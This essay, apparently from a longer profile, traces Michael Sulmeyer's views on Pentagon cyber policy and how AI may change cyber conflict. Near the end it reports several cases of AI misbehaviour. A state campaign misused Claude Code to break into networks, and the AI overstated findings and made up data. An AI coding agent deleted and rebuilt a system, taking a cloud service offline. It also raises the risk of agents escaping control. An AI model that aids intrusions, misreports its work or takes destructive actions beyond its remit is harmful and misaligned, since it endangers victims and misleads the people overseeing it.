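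He was more specific about smaller changes. The 2024 defense act required the Pentagon to study how the services supplied their cyber personnel, and he thought the department could use it to standardize things such as pay, which varied by service for the same role. The services also tracked readiness in different databases, so he wanted a single view of readiness across the department. He promised to coordinate this work with Cybercom 2.0, an effort to redesign Cyber Command's forces.

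He wanted no immediate change to the department's authority for cyber operations. He believed it already had the powers it needed, and said he would ask for more if he found a gap. The committee also complained that the Pentagon's legally required notices of sensitive cyber operations had become increasingly vague, and he promised to review them.

He supported keeping one officer in charge of both Cyber Command and the NSA. He wrote that the arrangement had helped protect elections and defense companies, and that ending it would increase risk at both organizations. This was also the administration's position, which the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of national intelligence had presented to Congress in May 2023.

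### Deterrence again

The committee asked whether deterrence is possible in cyberspace. In 2018 Sulmeyer had wanted to target hackers' capabilities rather than try to change their calculations. He now wrote that cyber operations "can contribute to deterrence objectives", especially in combination with other tools, by convincing potential adversaries that they would lose more than they gained from hostile activity. He didn't repeat his earlier objection that nobody can tell whether deterrence is working.

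At the hearing he gave the word a different meaning. Senator Angus King complained that adversaries attacked the United States in cyberspace every day with little fear of a response. Sulmeyer answered that the department imposes costs largely by defending forward, which he described as acting abroad to disrupt and degrade adversaries' capabilities. He had proposed something similar in 2018 as the alternative to deterrence.

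Senator Kirsten Gillibrand pressed him about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group whose intrusions into American infrastructure looked like preparation for an attack. He proposed giving the systems' owners better information and acting abroad to disrupt the hackers. She said the first part did not sound reassuring, since nobody would answer a plan to bomb the subway by handing out best practices. He agreed the response had to go further and said he would concentrate on Cyber Command's part, imposing consequences before an attack as well as after one. When she asked what that would involve, he said only that it depended on having skilled people who had worked on the same targets long enough to be ready.

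The most likely explanation for the change since 2018 is that he was speaking for the department. A nominee who told the committee that deterrence was a poor policy would have contradicted the administration's published strategy. In April 2025, after leaving office, he gave Lawfare a long interview about cyber threats. He did not bring up deterrence, and the interviewer did not ask about it.

But the threat had also changed. His 2018 article was mostly about constant hacking, while Volt Typhoon raised the possibility of a large attack on the United States during a war with China. Deterrence suits that case better, because Beijing would almost certainly understand that Washington would treat such an attack as serious. In his written answers, Sulmeyer thought China probably expected serious consequences for attacking American infrastructure in peacetime, but its intrusions showed that it wanted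 the option in a conflict. He may have concluded that deterrence works against some attacks and not others, though he did not put it this way to the Senate. That conclusion would fit his earlier view that deterrence could be one part of a package.

### Five months in office

Sulmeyer held the post for about five months. He described the job to Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School in November 2024. One team represented the department to the White House, other agencies and foreign governments, and another helped him oversee Cyber Command's purchasing and budget. When Lemley asked what he wanted to change, he named the future of Cyber Command. Its force of more than 6,000 people had at first trained and waited, like most military forces, but he thought a cyber force had to be active abroad before anything happened at home.

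The public record shows more about what he worked on than what he decided, and the evidence on his promises to Congress is mixed. In its 2025 questions to Sutton, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that notices of sensitive operations "continue to be vague". It also complained that reports required by law were often several years late. Sutton answered that the department had made a concerted effort on the backlog, especially since discussions with Congress in 2024, and that most of the highest-priority reports were forecast to be finished by early summer. She didn't mention Sulmeyer, who held the post for less than half of 2024.

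He explained his thinking on personnel most fully in the Lawfare interview *Cybersecurity Challenges and Opportunities* (Byman, Sulmeyer and Patja, 2025). He told Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor, that he had spent a great deal of time at the Pentagon on talent. For the last year or so the aim had been "sustained mastery", which meant keeping people in the difficult jobs the military had trained them for at great expense. The services tend to promote people for other things. Admitting that he was exaggerating a little, he said the Navy might train a sailor to do highly sophisticated work with a computer and then send the sailor to sea to paint the ship. He wanted specialists to be able to win promotion and move around while still using their training. Byman asked whether younger people might be better with new technology. Sulmeyer replied that the longer people stay on a hard target,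 the more new tools they should encounter.

This complaint about culture also supports the case for a separate cyber service, which could promote people for cyber work alone. Sulmeyer did not draw that conclusion in the interview and was more worried about the new administration's staff cuts. People hired through the Cyber Excepted Service, a special system Congress had set up for civilian cyber staff, might lack the usual job protections. That would make them among the easiest employees to dismiss, although the department had worked unusually hard to recruit them.

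He thought critical infrastructure outside the Pentagon was hard to defend because much of the equipment is old, states and towns often manage it, and private companies usually own it. The federal government can give these owners few orders, so he wanted officials to build relationships with them before an incident. Small defense subcontractors have no realistic chance against a foreign state, and the government usually passes them warnings weeks late, so he proposed giving them a secure computing environment to work in from the start. He expected state governments and insurance companies to set some of the standards that federal regulators did not. Ukraine, he said, had shown that "defense pays", because the work it did with American partners before the invasion had helped it withstand Russian attacks.

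### What followed under Katherine Sutton

Sutton had been Cyber Command's chief technology adviser and, before that, a congressional staffer working on cyber legislation. She disagreed with Sulmeyer most clearly over the rules for offensive operations. At her 2025 hearing, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*, she said it was time to reevaluate two measures from Trump's first term: National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which had relaxed the rules on using cyber weapons, and legislation that treats cyber operations as a traditional military activity. She cited the growing speed of attacks and the effects of AI. Both measures had already made operations easier to approve, and Sulmeyer had seen no need to go further. Sutton also argued that defenses alone would not deter adversaries, and promised to strengthen offensive capabilities.

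There was more continuity on personnel. DefenseScoop reported that Sutton has said the new force generation model under Cybercom 2.0 centers on "domain mastery", a phrase close to Sulmeyer's. That doesn't show the model was his, since Cybercom 2.0 was under way before he took office. In 2024 Sulmeyer had suggested standardizing pay, which is harder when some people already earn more than the common rate. In October 2026 the Pentagon was days from starting a new program, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, and some troops expected to lose money. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* that the department let the services keep their existing incentive schemes for another year.

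The argument over a separate service has also continued. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, complained that too many people treat the proposal as a verdict on Cyber Command's performance. The two issues should be kept separate because the command conducts the operations but depends on the services for most of the people who carry them out.

In September 2026 Sutton told a conference that her single priority was stronger cyber capabilities for the president and the defense secretary. "The demand far exceeds the supply we have," she said (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She said part of the demand arose because commanders, who once wanted cyber operations mainly to counter other hackers, now want them as part of wider military campaigns, for instance to deny an enemy its data before the shooting starts. In the best-known recent case, the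 operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, President Trump and others said a cyberattack had cut the power, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

Sutton gave no figures for the gap and did not say whether the shortage was of people, tools or access to targets. If the shortage is mainly of people, looser rules will do little to close the gap. Buchanan and Sulmeyer explained in 2016 that preparing an attack on a particular network can take skilled operators months. Permission to attack more targets would add to the requests waiting for those same operators.

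## Artificial intelligence: from a help to defenders in 2018 to a risk of strategic attack in 2026

In March 2018 Sulmeyer had proposed erasing hackers' computers, but his article on AI that September was much more defensive. He wrote *Beyond Killer Robots* with Kathryn Dura, then an intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The article argued that AI would do most in cyberspace by improving security, and that talk of autonomous weapons was drawing attention away from this (Sulmeyer and Dura, 2018). Either Sulmeyer or Dura had just spent a week in China discussing future wars with American and Chinese academics, and many of the Chinese participants spoke of AI almost entirely as armies of killer robots.

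They thought AI could help defenders know their own networks. Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, had said in a 2016 talk that a successful intruder often knows a network better than the people who built it. Software that learned what a network normally looks like could detect unusual changes, correct bad settings and leave staff more time for the most dangerous state campaigns. AI could also check the free open-source components that programmers reuse in most applications. One security executive said these could make up 90 percent of a program. Nobody is accountable for them, and no single company has much reason to pay for auditing millions of lines of code that others also use.

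Sulmeyer and Dura's main evidence was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams built systems that found and patched software flaws without human help, in seconds instead of days. The contest showed that machines could do this work, but it is weaker evidence that defenders would gain most from automation, because DARPA had written the programs for the contest and the systems also scored points by exploiting flaws in their rivals' software. Sulmeyer and Dura said little about the offensive part of the contest.

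They thought the technology for such tools existed, but the government had trouble buying and installing them. They wanted Congress to create a Major Force Program for AI, a budget category that gathers all the money for one mission across the Defense Department, like the one special operations forces already had. The program would show Congress what the department was spending on AI and might protect the money from a procurement system that can take 30 years to deliver a fighter jet. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Cyber Command first received dedicated AI funding in 2026, eight years after the proposal, and is using it to try out commercial products. That funding is much narrower than the department-wide budget category they proposed.

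By 2020 Sulmeyer was also writing about AI as a threat, though only briefly. In their article on Cyber Command, Nakasone and Sulmeyer said it was not hard to imagine an AI-powered worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that could disrupt phones and industrial machinery as well as personal computers. They did not say what AI would add. Ordinary worms use the same few methods everywhere, so a patch can stop them, while an AI-powered worm might look for a different way into each machine.

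Researchers built a prototype AI-powered computer worm in 2026, and Scientific American quotes their conclusion that self-sustaining threats of this kind "are no longer theoretical". In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly called it an important warning, but noted that it had spread among deliberately vulnerable machines in a controlled setting, without the monitoring and login barriers that companies use. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the exploit as the main obstacle to a highly damaging worm. The exploit has to work on widely used software, give the intruder extensive control and require no mistake by the user, and very few people can write one. GovAI estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers do so, the added damage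 would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

### Claude Mythos and the race to patch

GovAI surveyed its experts in 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them. Sulmeyer and Buchanan discussed Mythos on ChinaTalk in the spring of 2026. The program disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic, and he made most of the more enthusiastic claims about the model. He said it was nearly as good as the best human experts. It had found flaws, some of them decades old, in code that ordinary operating systems and browsers run. Sulmeyer had telephoned one of the original developers of software in which Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw, who was silent. Sulmeyer and Dura had wanted machines to audit this kind of shared code.

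The published transcript assigns some lines to the wrong speaker. A hopeful passage about a future in which most old flaws have patches and new code is secure appears under Sulmeyer's name, but it includes the words "as Michael said", so Buchanan probably spoke it. Sulmeyer replied that he doubted they could manage it.

He described success in cyberspace as a race that starts when an attacker learns of a flaw. The attacker wins by using the flaw before defenders have found it, fixed it and distributed the fix widely. If only the attacker knows about it, he said, it is "pretty open season". A model like Mythos speeds up both sides' search for flaws, but defenders still have to write the patch and get it installed. Some flaws will be in products whose makers stopped supporting them years ago and whose programmers have left.

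Sulmeyer also went through the five steps of an intrusion, using a framework that Buchanan had developed from Joyce's 2016 talk. The intruder studies the target, gets in, stays in without being noticed, moves through the network to the right machine, and produces an effect. Sulmeyer thought AI could help with every step, perhaps most with staying hidden, because an intruder has to blend in with normal activity and adapt when it changes, which is hard for a person to do remotely. He expected it to help least with the final effect. In 2018 he and Dura had expected AI to give defenders an advantage at noticing abnormal behavior. Some of that advantage disappears if AI is equally good at imitating normal behavior. Neither Sulmeyer nor Buchanan offered evidence on which use would prove stronger.

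Sulmeyer asked Buchanan whether Mythos would help governments send signals through cyberspace, "for the crowd that's obsessed with deterrence". Buchanan thought that it might give its owner some prestige, but that a government that wanted to attack with it would keep quiet so that nobody looked for the flaws.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given about 40 companies, including Apple and Google, early access to the model so that they could fix their software before others had anything similar. Sulmeyer said he could not think of a better way to give defenders a chance, and admired the cooperation among fierce competitors. Buchanan compared the program with the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. Sulmeyer said that process works when the company warned about a flaw fixes it urgently, and is disappointing when it does not.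 He welcomed Anthropic's promise to report after 90 days on what had been fixed, and proposed judging the program in six months by whether the partners had patched "10,000 or however many" serious flaws and made intrusions noticeably harder.

He called the outcome "a very open question". There was already reason for doubt. In March 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported security executives' view that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

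### Why cyberattacks have rarely been strategic

Sulmeyer (2026) made his most ambitious claim about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper published in July 2026 by RAND, an American research institute. He wrote that theorists, journalists and officials have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but that attackers have almost always used them tactically. He argued that AI will greatly expand the strategic potential of these weapons. He was thinking mainly of agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with some autonomy.

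A tactical effect is limited to one target or battle, while a strategic effect is broad and lasting and changes a country's power or choices. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine was tactical, since engineers restored the power by hand within hours and the government did nothing differently afterwards. A blackout that lasted for weeks and made a government abandon an ally would be strategic. Espionage is harder to classify. The 2015 theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management exposed the security clearance records of millions of people, and Just Security counts it among campaigns with strategic impact. Sulmeyer's claim that cyber operations have seldom had strategic effects is therefore more persuasive for attacks than for spying.

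Sulmeyer said operations have fallen short because attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, had to work through complicated classification rules, and had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

The effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict because they depend on things an intruder may not see, such as spare equipment or who is at work that day. The attack on TV5 Monde did less damage than it might have because technicians happened to be on site. A general who needs a radar disabled at a set time will therefore prefer a weapon with a known chance of working. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly lists short-lived capabilities with hard-to-predict effects among the features of cyber conflict.

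Classification matters because a government hides its access to foreign networks even from most of its own officers. The people planning a campaign may not know that an option exists, or may learn of it too late to plan around it. The shortage of experts matters because each serious target takes months of skilled work, so a state that can prepare a few attacks cannot produce hundreds just by ordering more.

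NotPetya, the self-spreading Russian program of 2017, fits these three limits unevenly. Its makers needed experts to write it but not to attack each victim, so they avoided the shortage of experts but gave up control of the program, which even damaged companies in Russia. The role of classification is the hardest to judge from outside, but it probably mattered less than usual because the attack did not have to fit into a battle plan and few other people needed to know about it. The damage was enormous enough to make NotPetya strategic in scale, but the attack was not strategic in its influence on Ukrainian policy, since it did not make Ukraine give up anything. The affected companies rebuilt their systems.

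Stuxnet, the earlier program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was at the other extreme. Its makers needed a great deal of expertise to tailor it to one kind of equipment. Until recently, an attacker had to choose between a program that hit many victims indiscriminately and an operation that experts designed for a single target. An AI agent that could study each network and adapt to it would remove much of the need to choose.

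Sulmeyer expected AI to affect all three limits but to ease the shortage of experts most, which he thought had been the main obstacle to strategic results. An organization with enough computing power can run another copy of an agent in minutes, whereas training another operator takes years. His emphasis on the shortage is understandable, since he had spent much of his time at the Pentagon trying to keep skilled operators in their jobs.

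Classification is harder to overcome. If AI cuts the time needed to prepare an attack from six months to a week, but lawyers, intelligence agencies and commanders still need two months to approve it, approval becomes the main delay. Criminal gangs have no such procedure, so they may gain more from cheap expertise than governments do, although few of them want strategic effects.

### Whether AI has to improve the final effect

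Sulmeyer's remark on ChinaTalk that AI might help least with effects can be reconciled with the RAND paper if strategic results come from the number and choice of targets. Disabling the computers of two hundred hospitals on the same day, rather than just one, could overwhelm a country's health system, even if the last step at each hospital were no more sophisticated than before. Sulmeyer's examples of effects were also about extracting data, and he did not mention destroying equipment.

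A few months earlier, in Axios' *The Big One* (February 2026), he had himself said that someone could already, in theory, misuse an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. AI would help choose the victims, which is part of the first step of an intrusion. In a wargame described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China also chose targets. It attacked the contractors that move supplies for the US military, and when the American side defended other things, it turned to the software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. A wargame shows which targets an agent would choose, but not whether it could break into them.

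Attempting many intrusions can also reduce some of the uncertainty about effects. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 intrusions and each has an even chance of working. If the chances are independent, about 50 will work, and the odds of fewer than 40 working are below 2 percent. A planner can use that forecast without knowing which intrusions will succeed. But if all 100 depend on the same flaw, one patch can stop them all, and the attacker is again relying on a single result. So an attacker would want agents that find different ways in, which is harder than running one method many times. None of this helps predict how the victim's government will react, and on Sulmeyer's definition that reaction is a large part of what makes an attack strategic.

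### The evidence on autonomous intrusions

The best-known case from 2025 supports the part of the argument about experts. Anthropic detected a campaign, probably by Chinese state hackers, that used its Claude Code tool to break into organizations' networks. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including searching for weak points, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. People still made some of the main strategic choices, checked the AI's reports for invented findings, and wrote the most advanced malware for the hardest targets.

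The campaign was espionage, so it provides no direct evidence about destructive effects. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* adds that the AI exploited familiar gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and sometimes overstated its findings or made up data. Such errors are more dangerous in a military operation than in espionage, where they waste some time, because a commander who is wrongly told that a power station is ready to be switched off may send aircraft based on that report.

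Newer models soon overtook the ones with these limits. Just Security reports that the security firm Irregular found leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn. Mythos came a few months later, and Buchanan said it had completed a simulated network intrusion that would have taken a person ten hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), compared agents with people on offensive tasks. Its title states its main finding, and it concluded that future tests need defenders who notice an attack and fight back, because simpler settings are now too easy for the models.

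The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* challenges Sulmeyer most directly, arguing that automation will change state operations least. It argues that operations against more important targets depend more on creativity and deception, and that automating them adds uncertainty to an already uncertain process. Keeping a person in charge reduces errors but gives up the speed of automation. If this is right, AI eases the shortage of experts only for operations that would not have been strategic anyway.

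Mythos found some flaws that skilled people had missed for decades, which weakens the point about creativity, at least for finding flaws. The point about deception has held up better, because tests without active defenders show little about whether an agent can fool a defender. Sulmeyer's guess that AI will be especially good at staying hidden goes against the Irregular Warfare Initiative's view of deception.

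AI can make expertise easier to get for defenders too. In a rapid review, which Galvin (2026) described in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies expected more danger at first and, with investment and coordination, better security in the long run. That is close to the hopeful account on ChinaTalk, probably Buchanan's, which Sulmeyer doubted would come true. The allied intelligence agencies cited by Regan (2026) in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* warned in June that models able to launch major attacks were months away. Which side gains more will depend on the other constraints each faces. For example, a small water company with an excellent AI adviser may still be unable to shut down its pumps to install a patch.

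States also may not use this greater potential. In the February Axios article, Nakasone, Sulmeyer's former superior, said that governments know the United States would respond to a direct attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well. This deterrence argument applies much better to China than to a criminal gang. The RAND paper's claim is about what attackers will be able to do, so it can be correct even if no government takes the risk.

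### Autonomy, release and control

Two days after the article about hospitals, Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reported Sulmeyer's advice that companies stop treating cyber defense as a matter of purchasing and compliance for the chief information officer. "It needs to be an operational problem," he said, meaning that the people responsible for a company's main work should also be responsible for defending the company.

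On ChinaTalk, he applied the same idea to the armed forces. He said a model that only warns a person about a possible intruder will be too slow, but that commanders are right to hesitate before giving it control of a sensitive network. He worried that officials would sacrifice speed to protect human accountability and normal business, and thought they would have to accept some risk. In 2024 he had told the Senate that he would keep a human in the loop. The two statements are consistent if people set limits in advance and the model acts within them, but he did not describe such limits. An outage at Amazon illustrates the risk. According to a Financial Times report cited by Axios, an AI coding agent took part of the company's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to delete and rebuild the system it was working on.

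By supporting Glasswing, he in effect supported giving defenders access to powerful models first. He also wanted American offensive operators to adopt the technology and keep their lead. These aims conflict in practice, because Cyber Command can no longer use a flaw once Glasswing's partners repair it. The government's disclosure process exists to settle such conflicts, but he did not say how it should treat the thousands of flaws that a private company's model finds.

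Buchanan argued for export controls to keep advanced computing power from China. Sulmeyer agreed that the United States needed to win, but did not comment on the controls. He also did not discuss AI systems escaping human control, either in that conversation or in his comments to Axios. Nakasone raised the possibility in Axios of a state losing control of an agent inside a food or water system and accidentally causing a disaster. Sulmeyer did ask whether countries had waited too long to agree on rules for AI. Israeli colleagues had told him about ten years earlier that this had happened with cyber operations, because governments accept limits most easily before they know how useful a technology will be.
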